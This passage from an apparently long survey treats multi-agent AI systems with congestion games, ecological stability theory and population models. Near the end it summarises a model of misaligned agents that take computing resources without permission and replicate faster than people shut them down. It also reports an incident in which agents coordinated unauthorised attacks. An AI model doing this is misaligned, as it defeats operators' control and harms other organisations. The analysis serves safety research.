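| None | 96 | Nearly everyone changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 | Moderate swings |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 64 | Close to an even split |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers would follow it | 95 | About 96% stayed on one road |

The warning drove agents away from the emptier road because each expected the others to go there. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road took 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by switching alone. Hardly any did, and the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of the longest runs. As in El Farol, a forecast that everyone acted on made itself false. (The section on markets and prices covers experiments on bank runs, where shared expectations also matter.)

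Warning only some of the agents worked much better than warning all of them. In groups of 20 where the others saw yesterday's times, the average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. Unwarned agents chose the emptier road about 70% of the time, and warned agents about 4% of the time. If 30% of the agents are warned, these rates average to an even split. The actual splits were less even than this average predicts, but the opposing responses still largely cancelled out.

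All-human groups playing the same game stayed near an even split, with or without the warning. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes a trip, compared with 80 for the agents. Models from two other companies also shifted away from the emptier road after the warning, but did not settle on the other one.

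The format of shared information can determine whether agents synchronise. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed agents on a circle, where each one read the others' positions and then moved forward, stayed or moved back. Groups running on GPT synchronised when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms. Groups running on Claude did the reverse at the stronger of two levels of interaction between agents. A format that prevents synchronisation with one company's model may therefore cause it with another's.

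### Language models at the bar

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents at random points on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents could talk to their neighbours, and their prompts didn't tell them to go to the bar or to avoid crowds. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12.

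All 20 agents ran on the same model, but they built up different memories as they moved and talked. One regularly left the bar to make room for others. The set-up probably also made herding less likely, because agents started at different distances from the bar and so arrived at different times, and those inside learned at every step whether it was crowded. When the bar was crowded, the share of agents inside who stayed fell from 77% to 42%.

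In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) used a repeated version of the bar game in which ten agents chose at the same time and the bar could hold 70% of them. All ten ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. They varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see. Seeing more of these choices tended to lower the group's total payoff in the bar game and in two games about contributing to a common fund. It tended to help, or made no difference, in games where the agents gained by matching each other or by sharing discoveries.

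A likely reason is that agents who see more of the same history respond to it more similarly. The pattern of links also mattered. With 40 links, the worst arrangement for the bar and common-fund games was two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge. Ilami and Heydari tested only one model and one congestion game, so other models may behave differently.

Mori and Johnson tested several models in groups of three or four agents and told the agents the group size and the bar's capacity. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8%. Agents tossing fair coins would overload it in 31%. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs differed in other ways too, including the personalities that the prompts assigned, so the gap between larger and smaller models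 may not be due to model size. All these models are older than those in the server experiment.

Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning linked the agents' choices, but correlation can't be the whole explanation. An overload requires at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% implies average demand of at least 2.2 requests, above the capacity of two. Four independent agents would produce the same rate if each made a request 74% of the time.

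Excess demand also seems to explain the overcrowding in the personality tests. With three agents and room for one, groups prompted to be cautious overloaded the bar in 25% of rounds, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. Choices within these groups were nearly uncorrelated, and the optimists overloaded the bar because they went too often. The scoring rule encouraged some of this attendance, because agents also earned a point for staying away when the bar was overcrowded. Three independent agents earn the most points by each going half the time, which overloads the bar in 50% of rounds.

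### Seven small models and a scarce resource

Johnson (2026) reports in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that differences between agents can increase overload. Seven agents, running on six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. In each round, each agent's model read a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next one. Outside code then calculated the probability its model assigned to demand fitting within capacity. Each agent had a disposition between 0 and 1. At 1 it followed its model's forecast, and at 0 it did the opposite.

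Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. At level 1, identical agents tossed weighted coins. At level 2, identical agents adjusted their dispositions in response to rewards. At level 3, agents used different models and had fixed dispositions, while at level 4 they used different models and adjusted their dispositions. Level 5 added a mechanism that sorted agents with similar dispositions into groups called tribes. The results for levels 1 and 2 come from calculations, and those for levels 3 to 5 come from simulations of 500 rounds.

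When the resource could serve fewer than half of the agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. When it could serve four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overloads fell almost to zero. The curves crossed where capacity divided by population was about 0.5, and they did so with 11 and 15 agents too. Johnson concludes that this ratio determines whether sophistication helps. For example, seven electric cars should all run the same cheap software if they share two chargers, but varied models that learn if they share five.

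However, the level 1 agents had information that the others lacked. They randomly chose to request with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents, which makes average demand equal to capacity. The other agents knew neither the capacity nor the number of agents. The comparison therefore mixes a difference in sophistication with a difference in knowledge.

Direct calculations, which are not Johnson's results, show how much this could matter. At levels 4 and 5, the dispositions started out evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If the models agree on a forecast, the followers and opposers balance, and the average chance of a request is one half whatever the capacity. For seven agents, the table compares coins weighted by C/N, fair coins, and a single fair coin that all seven follow.

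| Capacity | Overload with coins weighted by C/N | Overload with separate fair coins | Overload with one fair coin for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% | 50% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% | 50% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% | 50% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% | 50% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% | 50% |

Separate fair coins do worse than the weighted coins up to a capacity of three and better from four upwards. They produce the same crossover near one half without any learning, tribes or differences between models. At a capacity of one, they also come close to the 91.5% that Johnson measured at level 5. The crossover is therefore weak evidence about intelligence, since it may mostly reflect demand that stays near half of the population whatever the capacity. At high capacity, overload is near zero, but much of the resource goes unused.

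Adding tribes reduced overload when the resource was scarce (by about 12 percentage points at a capacity of two) but increased it when the resource was plentiful. Johnson attributes this to tribes limiting the size of a herd. The agents usually formed two groups of three and left one agent alone. The size of the swings depends on the sum of the squares of the group sizes, which is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 in this case, compared with 49 for a single herd of seven and 7 for seven independent agents.

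But smaller swings prevent overloads only if average demand is within capacity. When capacity is one, an overload rate of 91.5% implies that average demand is at least 1.8, and smaller swings around that average would make overloads more frequent. So the tribes may have helped under scarcity for some other reason, such as a change in average demand.

The paper also reports that some agents did very well while the system was failing. At a capacity of one, followers in tribes won 84% of the time. Most of these wins must have come from staying away from the resource, since agents scored a point for doing so when it was overloaded, and it was overloaded in nine rounds out of ten.

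### When differences between agents help

The table above helps explain how differences between agents can both stabilise a system and worsen overload. At a capacity of two, seven agents that follow one coin overload the resource in 50% of rounds, while seven with separate coins do so in 77%. At a capacity of five, separate coins reduce the rate from 50% to 6%. When agents decide independently, demand is usually closer to its average, so overloads become rare if that average is below capacity and common if it is above.

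Overload frequency can be a misleading measure, though. At a capacity of two, the single coin causes fewer overloads only because half of the time nobody requests the resource. If an overloaded server still processes as many jobs as it can, as in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, separate coins complete an average of 1.93 jobs a round and the single coin only 1.00. Johnson counted overloads, whereas Ezaki and colleagues counted completed jobs, so the same change in behaviour could look harmful in one study and helpful in the other.

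Head starts, private numbers and selective warnings all led agents with the same options to act differently in the same round, but using different models doesn't guarantee this. Luna, Haiku, Sol and Opus come from two companies, but after reading about the success at A they made nearly the same choice, so a group that mixed them would still have completed about six jobs. Gemini's agents leaned towards B. If three of the nine agents had run on Gemini and six on Haiku, and each had chosen as it did in its own group, they would have completed about 7.7 jobs on average. This is more than either model's agents completed with private numbers, and more than identical agents can average by choosing independently.

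Differences among agents spread their choices around an average, but setting that average at the right level takes knowledge of the resource. Before they saw the record of a success, Sol's agents sent 213 of 216 requests to B, and A would have been little used however the other three were divided. The agents needed shared evidence to learn that A was worth using, and then separate inputs to avoid all using it at once. Weighted coins need even more information, because an agent has to know both the capacity and the number of competitors to set the odds. A server's owner can publish its capacity, but the number of competitors is much harder to know in an open system, where agents come and go without notice.

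## How size and connections affect stability

In the models so far, each agent responds to the total load on a resource, regardless of which agents produce it. Many software agents also depend on particular other agents. For example, a booking agent may call a payment agent, which calls a fraud checker. Food webs have the same structure, since each species eats, competes with or helps only some of the others.

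Before the 1970s, most ecologists expected larger and more connected food webs to be more stable. *Diversity/Complexity/Stability* (Dunne) traces this belief that "complexity begets stability" back at least to 1880. In 1955 Robert MacArthur argued that a food web becomes more stable as energy gains more paths through it. Charles Elton added that mathematical models with one predator and one prey fluctuate a lot. However, *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (Dougoud, Vinckenbosch and colleagues, 2016) points out that nobody at the time had tested whether models with more species fluctuate less.

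In 1970 Mark Gardner and Ross Ashby simulated randomly connected systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables. The systems were usually stable when few of the possible connections were present, but suddenly became unstable as the number of connections rose. Two years later the physicist turned ecologist Robert May derived a general rule for large systems. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024), May took the idea from Eugene Wigner, who had used large random matrices to explain measurements of uranium nuclei.

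### The community matrix

May's rule applies to the community matrix, a table that shows how a small change in each member affects every other member near equilibrium. A member can be a species, an agent or a group of agents.

Suppose there are two agents. If either is busier than usual, its activity falls back at a rate of 1 for each unit of excess. This tendency to return to normal is called self-regulation, d. Each agent also creates work for the other, which raises the other's activity at a rate of 0.5 for each unit of excess. The community matrix is:

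| | Effect of agent 1 | Effect of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On agent 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| On agent 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

If both agents are one unit too busy, each returns to normal at a rate of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If one is a unit too busy and the other a unit too idle, each returns at a rate of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. In both patterns, the two agents' deviations stay in the same proportion as they shrink, and the patterns' growth rates, −0.5 and −1.5, are the eigenvalues of the matrix. Any other small disturbance is a combination of these two patterns.

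If each agent raised the other's activity by 1.5 instead of 0.5, the first eigenvalue would be +0.5. The two agents would then drive each other's activity up, even though each is stable alone. A system with 100 members has 100 eigenvalues, some of which may be complex. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part gives the speed of oscillation. The equilibrium is locally stable if every real part is negative, as with the chain of weights in the first section.

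### May's criterion

May considered a system of S members, each with the same self-regulation d. Any member affects any other with probability C, called the connectance. Each effect is as likely to be positive as negative and has a typical size s.

A rough argument gives the criterion. Suppose every member is about u away from its usual level, some above and some below. About SC others affect any given member, and each pushes it up or down by about su. Because the signs are random, the pushes partly cancel, and their total is typically √(SC) times a single push. Self-regulation pulls the member back by du. The disturbance should therefore fade if:

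s√(SC) < d

Allesina and Tang (2012) explain in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* that the eigenvalues of a large random matrix lie in a disc centred on −d with radius s√(SC). If the radius is less than d, the whole disc lies to the left of zero and every disturbance fades.

For example, let s = 0.3, C = 0.1 and d = 1. With 100 members, s√(SC) is 0.95, which is less than d, so the system is stable. With 150 members, it is 1.16, which is greater than d, so the system is unstable. The largest stable system with these values has 111 members.

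A system near its stability limit recovers slowly. With 50 members, the slowest pattern of disturbance fades at a rate of 0.33 per unit of time. With 100 members, the rate is 0.05, so the disturbance takes about 20 units of time to shrink by two thirds, compared with about three for the smaller system.

The criterion describes what usually happens in large systems, though individual matrices can be exceptions. In one of Allesina and Tang's tests, the formula gave a limit of 40 members, but at least half of the 1,000 random matrices were stable at 50.

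Size affects stability only through SC, the number of links per member. A system with 1,000 members and a connectance of 0.01 has ten links per member, like the 100-member example, and is just as stable. Growth alone does not destabilise a system if each agent still deals with about ten others, but growth at constant connectance does, because existing members gain links as new ones join.

An uneven distribution of links makes matters worse. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, a set of lecture notes, gives a version of the criterion for this case:

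s√(SC(1 + h)) < d

Here h is the variance in the number of links per member, divided by the square of the average. If half of the 100 members have 18 links and the other half have two, the average is still ten but h is 0.64. The left side rises from 0.95 to 1.21, so the system is unstable.

### Cooperation, competition and opposite effects

May's random signs mix several kinds of relationship, and Allesina and Tang worked out separate stability criteria for each. In predator–prey pairs one member gains and the other loses, in mutualism both gain, and in competition both lose. The table gives the results of their formulas for the example, with effects drawn from a normal distribution, at the original strength and at a third of it.

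| Type of link | Largest stable system, s = 0.3 | Largest stable system, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | 42 | 126 |
| Equal mixture of mutualism and competition | 41 | 373 |
| Competition | 43 | 404 |
| Random signs | 111 | 999 |
| Predator–prey | 841 | 7,573 |

Predator–prey pairs are stabilising because they counteract changes. If prey increase, predators increase too and reduce the prey again. Pairs in which both effects have the same sign, such as two competitors, reinforce changes. When one competitor grows, the other shrinks, which helps the first to grow further.

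Another problem with mutualism is that the effects add up instead of cancelling. If all the members are slightly too active, each one's partners all push its activity higher at once. The total push grows in proportion to the number of partners, whereas with random signs it grows only with the square root of that number. Making the effects three times weaker therefore raises the limit on the number of partners about ninefold for random signs but only threefold for mutualism.

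Baron distinguishes the two kinds of instability by how members move: they oscillate more and more widely around the equilibrium when their effects on each other have random signs, but move away from it together when the average effect is strongly positive. An operator could therefore tell from the start of a failure whether agents were overcorrecting or reinforcing each other's changes.

Allesina and Tang also found that the realistic patterns of links they tested made systems less stable. With s = 0.5, C = 0.1 and d = 1, predator–prey systems without further structure were stable up to 314 members in at least half of their simulations. Arranging the links like a food web reduced this limit to 298 in one standard model and 149 in another, both still well above the limit of 50 for systems with random signs. Nested mutualism, in which the partners of specialists are also partners of generalists,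 reduced the limit for mutualism from 16 to 9, because some generalists have very many partners.

The spread of strengths also affects stability. If the typical strength s stays the same, weak links make a predator–prey system less stable, because a strong effect is then often paired with one too weak to correct it. In the example with s = 0.3, replacing the normal distribution with a uniform one, which has fewer very weak links, raises the limit from 841 to 1,777. If every effect were exactly +0.3 in one direction and −0.3 in the other, there would be no limit.

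### Groups and hierarchies

In 1989 Hogg, Huberman and the ecologist Jacqueline McGlade applied this kind of analysis to the organisation of large systems. They found that cooperative systems without structure become unstable as they grow, and that a hierarchy can prevent this.

Adding agents can make a system unstable even when each agent has only a small effect on the others. Suppose that when an agent is one unit too active, it raises the activity of every other agent by 0.02 units, while self-regulation lowers its own by 1 unit. If 100 agents are all one unit too active, the others raise each agent's activity by 99 × 0.02 = 1.98 units. This is more than self-regulation can offset, so the system is unstable. With these values, it is stable only with 50 agents or fewer.

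Suppose the 100 agents are divided into ten groups of ten, and agents in different groups affect each other by only 0.002. Each agent then receives 0.18 from its own group and 0.18 from the other 90 agents. The total of 0.36 is well below 1. If ten such systems join into a larger one, and the effect between them is again ten times weaker, the 900 additional agents add another 0.18. Each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount, so the hierarchy remains stable with 100,000 agents.

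This depends on how quickly the effects weaken. If they fell only fivefold at each level, each level would add twice as much as the one below it, and a hierarchy of 1,000 agents would be unstable. Raising the effect between the ten original groups from 0.002 to 0.01 would also destabilise all 100 agents, although each group would be very stable alone. *The Instability of Markets* (Hogg, Huberman and Youssefmir, 1995) similarly argues that as the links between stable financial markets grow stronger, the combined system becomes more likely to be unstable.

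May had already used Gardner and Ashby's results to suggest that blocks might make a system more stable. Randomly connected systems with 12 members and 15% connectance were almost never stable. Systems split into three separate blocks of four members, with 45% connectance inside each block, were stable 35% of the time.

Dividing the system into blocks helps more in that example than it would in a large system. Both arrangements have about 1.8 links per member, so May's criterion does not distinguish between them. The blocks are more likely to be stable because chance has a larger effect in a small system. Each block of four is stable about 70% of the time, and all three are stable together about 35% of the time. Larger blocks would benefit less from chance. For a designer, weak links between groups are a more dependable safeguard than the division into groups itself.

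"Hierarchy" can also mean a ranking. *Generalised Lotka-Volterra model with hierarchical interactions* (Poley, Baron and Galla, 2023) models communities in which species gain more, on average, from species ranked below them than from those ranked above. A strong ranking made the community stable but reduced the number of species in it.

### Whether the equilibrium exists

May's calculation assumes an equilibrium and tests whether small disturbances fade. Dougoud and colleagues object that a large system may have no feasible equilibrium, meaning one where every member is present in a positive amount. A matrix can pass May's test even when the corresponding equations balance only if some species have negative populations.

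They used the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of interacting populations. With equal growth rates and self-regulation of 1, these are:

dx_i/dt = x_i(1 − x_i + Σ a_ij x_j)

Here x_i is the abundance of member i, and a_ij is the effect of member j on member i. Each population grows when the expression in brackets is positive and shrinks when it is negative. At a feasible equilibrium, the expression is zero for every member.

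Dougoud and colleagues studied what happens as a system grows while its links weaken just enough to keep satisfying May's criterion. They proved that, when the signs of the links are random, the abundances that balance the equations approach independent draws from a normal distribution, so each has some chance of being negative. If each abundance had a 99% chance of being positive, all of them would be positive 37% of the time in a system of 100 members and 0.7% of the time in a system of 500. Simulations with mutualistic, competitive and predator–prey links gave the same result.

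The 100-member example fares much worse. With s = 0.3, the abundances average 1 but have a standard deviation of about 3, so each has only a 63% chance of being positive. The chance that all 100 are positive is about one in 10²⁰, and s would have to be about 0.12 for that chance to be one half. Requiring all the members to survive is therefore much stricter than May's criterion. These figures are approximate calculations, not published results.

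Dougoud and colleagues showed that if links weaken faster as the system grows, then with random signs and positive growth rates, a feasible equilibrium is almost certain and May's criterion is easily satisfied. They object to assuming that a feasible equilibrium exists, but they also showed that May's criterion remains valid for large random systems when one does.

### Extinction and alternative outcomes

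A Lotka–Volterra system without a feasible equilibrium doesn't have to collapse. Some members die out, and the rest may settle. Baron gives a criterion for the survivors, which for random signs is:

s√(φSC) < d

Here φ is the fraction of members that survive. Extinctions reduce the number of links, so they can bring an unstable system back within the limit. The next table shows approximate outcomes for the running example, calculated with the theory for very large communities.

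| Members at the start | s√(SC) at the start | Survivors | s√(SC) among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 71 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 1.16 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 222 | 1.41 | 111 | 1.00 |

The 150-member system, which does not satisfy May's stability criterion, loses about 60 members and then becomes stable. The 100-member system, which does satisfy it, still loses about 29. Both end up stable, but these losses would be unacceptable if each member did a job that no other could do.

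Members with helpful partners are more likely to survive, so the survivors are not a random sample. *Breakdown of random-matrix universality in persistent Lotka–Volterra communities* (2022) shows that this selection changes the pattern of the survivors' effects on one another. Predicting all their eigenvalues correctly requires the full statistics of that pattern, not just its average and spread. The last column of the table is therefore a guide to when the survivors settle, but it does not fully describe how they respond to disturbances.

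Above about 222 members, the equations no longer lead to a single steady state. Abundances may keep fluctuating, or the outcome may depend on the starting point. The second can happen with only two competitors. Suppose each reduces the other's growth by 1.5 times its own abundance. They could coexist at 0.4 each, but that equilibrium is unstable, so whichever starts with a small lead grows to 1 and eliminates the other. Two software agents competing for the same users could end up the same way, and the winner may not be the better program.

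### Objections from real networks and large shocks

James and colleagues (2015) examined 21 community matrices derived from field data on food webs and found them orders of magnitude more stable than random matrices. Predator–prey pairing did not explain the difference. The pattern of who eats whom mattered less than how the strength of a species' interactions related to its place in the food web.

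This agrees with Allesina and Tang's finding that realistic links alone don't improve stability. They suggest that a predator with many kinds of prey may affect each one only weakly, which would offset the destabilizing effect of its many links. Robert May also expected real ecosystems to have special features that kept them stable, and challenged ecologists to find them. The criterion is best read as a baseline for a system without such features.

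Experiments give that baseline some support. Baron describes work by Hu and colleagues on laboratory communities of microbes. Adding species or strengthening their interactions changed the communities' dynamics from stable to unstable.

*Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, April 2026) returned to May's question without using random matrices. Thorne used a method that dates back to the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov in 1892, which is to look for a measure of the total disturbance that always shrinks. If one exists, the equilibrium is stable.

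The simplest measure is the sum of the squares of all the members' displacements. Its rate of change depends only on self-regulation and on the average of the two effects in each pair. If one member raises another by 0.3 and the second lowers the first by 0.3, the average is zero, so the pair contributes nothing. If the effects are 0.3 and −0.1, the pair contributes 0.1. Thorne shows that a system is stable if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these averages is smaller than the weakest member's self-regulation. A system of any size can meet this condition if the effects within its pairs come close enough to cancelling.

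Thorne accepts May's result for systems without structure but disputes the conclusion many people drew from it, that larger systems are less stable in general. This correction seems fair, although Allesina and Tang had already reached much the same conclusion about tightly coupled predators and prey. Thorne's method also allows self-regulation to differ between members and gives a minimum speed of recovery. But it applies to one matrix at a time, so the user has to know the matrix, and a computer could then find the eigenvalues directly.

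The 100-member example fails the simplest test, because the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of averages is about 1.34, which is more than the self-regulation of 1. Failing this test does not prove instability, and the system is still stable, but certain disturbances at first grow at a rate of 0.34 per unit of time before they fade. To avoid any initial growth, the system could have at most 55 members.

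Such growth matters because a disturbance that becomes large before it fades may push some agents to their limits, where the equations change, as they did for the chain of weights. Allesina and Tang acknowledge that natural systems may operate far from equilibrium, but they defend local analysis for large systems because measuring everything a full simulation requires would be impractical. Local analysis can rule out designs that would fail even without a large shock, but a system that passes still needs to be tested with realistic shocks.

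### What the matrix would mean for software

For software agents, an entry in the matrix could be how much one agent's rate of activity changes when another becomes slightly busier. The activity might be requests per minute, tasks in progress or money spent. A positive entry means one agent creates work for another, and a negative entry means it takes work or capacity away.

Huberman and Hogg's resource model can be written in this form. Each agent has a probability of using resource 1 and responds to the average probability across the whole population. In the two-resource example with σ = 0.25 and 100 agents, each agent's effect on every other is about −0.034 times the re-evaluation rate. These effects are all negative and equal, so a shared disturbance fades faster than it would without them. If the population doubles, each effect halves. The model therefore stays stable at any size when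 information is current, even though every agent affects every other.

Whether growth is dangerous in other systems also depends on whether each link weakens as an agent gains more of them. If each agent divides a fixed capacity to respond among its contacts, going from 10 to 15 contacts in the example with random signs would reduce s from 0.3 to 0.2. The 150-member system would then have a value of 0.77 instead of 1.16, and would be more stable than the 100-member one. But an agent that carries out every request in full responds just as strongly to its fifteenth contact as to its first. Limiting the total work an agent accepts could therefore matter more than limiting the number of agents.

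Agents and the resources they use have opposite effects on each other. More free capacity attracts jobs, and more jobs reduce free capacity. A central coordinator and its agents can interact in the same way. Suppose a coordinator exchanges signals with 100 agents, the strength of each effect is 0.15, and self-regulation is 1. If the coordinator sends out more work when agents are busy, the effects reinforce each other. Their combined strength is √100 × 0.15 = 1.5, which exceeds the self-regulation, so activity keeps growing. If the coordinator sends out less work when agents are busy, disturbances oscillate but fade, however many agents there are.

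These calculations assume that effects are immediate. A delay can cause overcorrection, as it did on the ARPANET, so the advantage of opposite effects depends on agents having current information.

Nobody appears to have published a measured community matrix for a working population of software agents. A population of 100 has 9,900 possible effects of one agent on another, and a language model may respond differently after a change to its prompt. The experiment is easier with software than in nature, because an operator can slow one agent slightly and record what the others do. A simpler option is to disturb the whole system slightly and time its recovery. If recovery takes longer each time the operator adds agents, the system may be approaching its limit.

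### Group size and network shape in language-model populations

Experiments with language models have measured a simpler quantity, the strength with which an agent follows the majority. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2024), Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia gave agents two options with no reason to prefer either. Each agent saw what the others currently supported and then chose. The probability of choosing the first option followed an S-shaped curve:

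P = ½[1 + tanh(β(2f − 1))]

Here f is the share of agents that support the first option, and β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. The slope of the curve near an even split is β. As in the resource-choice equation, an even split is stable if the slope is below 1. If it is above 1, a small majority attracts more supporters until most of the group agrees.

De Marzo and colleagues found that β was smaller in larger groups. Each model therefore had a critical group size, beyond which its agents could not reach agreement. The critical size grew exponentially with the model's language ability, and for the most capable models it was about ten times the size of a typical informal human group.

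Here, the even split becomes more stable as the group grows, because agents in a larger group respond less strongly to the majority. That stability would be useful if the agents were choosing between two servers, but harmful if they were choosing between two incompatible message formats. The agents' choices had no effect on speed or cost, so the measured slope may not apply to agents that compete for a resource.

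Agents can also reach agreement without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name. The agents remembered only their own recent encounters. Shared conventions emerged in populations of 24 to 200 agents, and a large enough committed minority could later replace a convention. Limiting each agent to a few contacts therefore does not prevent the whole population from making the same choice when every contact rewards agreement.

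In Ilami and Heydari's bar game, two clusters joined by a narrow bridge did worst. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for weakly linked groups, because the links in the game carried information about past choices, and Ilami and Heydari measured payoffs instead of recovery from a disturbance. A group that is cut off from the rest may contain its own failures and still choose badly because its members all see the same history. To test May's criterion directly, researchers would need to disturb settled populations of different sizes and time how long each takes to recover.

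## When the number of agents grows or collapses

The resource-choice equation tracks the share of agents on each server but takes the number of agents as given, so it can hide a fall in that number. If the office had 300 jobs, a 60–40 split would still balance the servers, but each job would get only a third of a unit a minute, and its owner might shut it down. The number of jobs could then fall towards zero while the share on each server stayed at equilibrium.

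Modeling a changing population requires an equation for the number of agents, N, that adds births and subtracts deaths. Lotka–Volterra models do this for several species, and some species can die out. A population can also die out without competitors. Once N reaches zero, it stays there unless something outside the population starts a new agent.

### What counts as a birth or a death

A program can pause and resume, or sit on a disk without running, so its birth and death need a definition. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count active AI systems, not machines or processes. A birth happens when a new or existing system joins the population and can help add more members. Copying a program's files or restarting a stopped agent doesn't count unless it leaves one more working member. A death happens when an agent uses up its computing budget, loses access to something it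 needs, or is shut down.

A controller and its internal subagents count as one member if they act as one system, so a coordinator that launches 50 such subagents for an afternoon's work adds no members to the population. This way of counting is useful for studying whether a population can sustain itself, but an operator worried about server load would also count the subagents.

### Growth up to a carrying capacity

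Suppose each agent in the office is worth running only if it gets at least half a unit of work done a minute. Owners start more agents while the existing ones do better than this, and shut some down when they do worse. The servers together do 100 units a minute, so the number of agents settles at 200. Ecologists call this the carrying capacity, K, the largest population that an environment can sustain.

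The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published the standard equation for such growth in 1838:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the growth rate of a population far below its limit, K. With r at 0.1 a day and K at 200, a population of 20 grows by 1.8 agents a day, one of 100 grows by 5, and one of 180 grows by 1.8. Above 200 the population shrinks. Any population that starts above zero approaches K and returns to it after a small disturbance.

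Old information can destabilise this equilibrium, as it did the split between the servers. This happens when r times the delay exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. If r is 0.1 a day, the equilibrium stays stable as long as owners use population figures less than about 16 days old.

The limit can also act on births alone. In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, Mao and Tino (2026) multiply their agents' fertility by (1 − N/K). The limit doesn't affect deaths, which are more common among agents that are old or out of energy. Such a population settles below K. For example, if fertility is 0.2 and 5% of agents die at each step, births match deaths when N is three quarters of K.

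*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a population of agents that grew exponentially over 200 steps when nothing in the environment limited growth. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and lived on a grid with plentiful food. Staying still used one unit of energy, moving used two and reproducing used 150, and an agent died when its energy reached zero. The prompt didn't tell agents to survive or reproduce, but they did both, and few died.

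The limit came from outside the simulated world, because every agent made paid calls to a language model. The rising cost restricted the researchers to one cheap model for this experiment. In later runs they allowed reproduction only while there were fewer than 60 agents. A cap like this is simple, but enforcing it requires counting the whole population.

### Regulating agents on a network without counting them

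*Ecology Based Decentralized Agent Management System*, by Peysakhov, Cicirello and Regli, proposes using food to keep a suitable number of agents on a wireless network whose devices come and go. Each agent moves from device to device and carries out tasks, and each task provides food. The agent uses up food at a steady rate, dies if it runs out, and may divide in two if it has plenty.

If every device produces c units of food per step and every agent uses d, production matches consumption when:

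number of agents = number of devices × c/d

This is a carrying capacity that the designer can set. In the main simulations c was 1 and d was 5, so every five devices could support one agent. An agent with less than 400 units of food never reproduced, one with more than 1,200 always did, and the probability of reproducing rose linearly between those levels. Peysakhov and colleagues found that they needed this gradual rise to avoid oscillations. Devices followed the same rule, so a pile of uncollected food could start a new agent even after all the existing agents had died.

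The researchers ran the simulation 15 times for each network size, with 90,000 steps in each run. The number of agents stayed close to its target of 7 on a network of 35 devices, 4.6 on 23 devices and 3 on 15 devices. With eight devices the target was 1.6, and the number varied more because the population kept dying out.

Each recovery then overshot. After 400 steps without any agents, eight devices together hold at least 3,200 units of food, enough to feed one agent for 640 steps. A new agent that empties three of these devices is almost certain to divide. Its descendants multiply on the stored food, and when that runs out there are too many for the devices to support. The agents' own reserves also delay the fall in population, since an agent with 400 units can live for 80 steps without eating.

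When the target was exactly one agent, the number never changed, because a single agent could survive the whole run on what the devices produced.

The researchers also changed the number of devices during a run, from 23 to 15 to 8 and then to 35. Agents on a device that shut down died with it. The population still followed its target closely, except while there were eight devices. Slow connections caused more difficulty. When a move could take up to 16 steps instead of one, the average population stayed within 10% of the target but varied much more, because some agents starved before reaching enough food.

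These results show that local rules can hold a small population near a chosen size in simulation. Peysakhov and colleagues tuned the settings by hand, and each device could reach every other device in all the simulated networks. The method also relies on agents obeying the rules, which nobody can guarantee in an open system.

### When a population has to be large enough to grow

With a carrying capacity, each agent does best when there are few others, because it has more of the resources to itself. Cooperation can reverse this. In 1932 the ecologists W. C. Allee and E. S. Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. If the benefit of company is large enough, a population shrinks below some critical size and grows above it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

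Crawley and Tanaka apply this idea to misaligned agents, meaning agents that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They ask when such agents could obtain computing resources without permission and use them to start more agents faster than people shut them down. Their concern comes partly from an incident at OpenAI, where agents used an internal message board to coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems.

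In the simplest version of their model, each agent works alone. An attempt to add agents lasts for an average time τ (the letter stood for a delay in earlier sections) and succeeds with probability q. Each success adds κ agents on average, and over the same period the population loses a fraction μ of its members. The expected number of agents then follows:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. N multiplies both the additions and the losses, so it does not affect which is larger, and there is no critical population size.

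Now suppose that all the agents work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with a probability p(N) that rises with their number. A success adds κ agents for each existing member, or κN in total:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The condition for growth is now that p(N) exceeds μ/κ, and a larger group may meet it where a smaller one can't.

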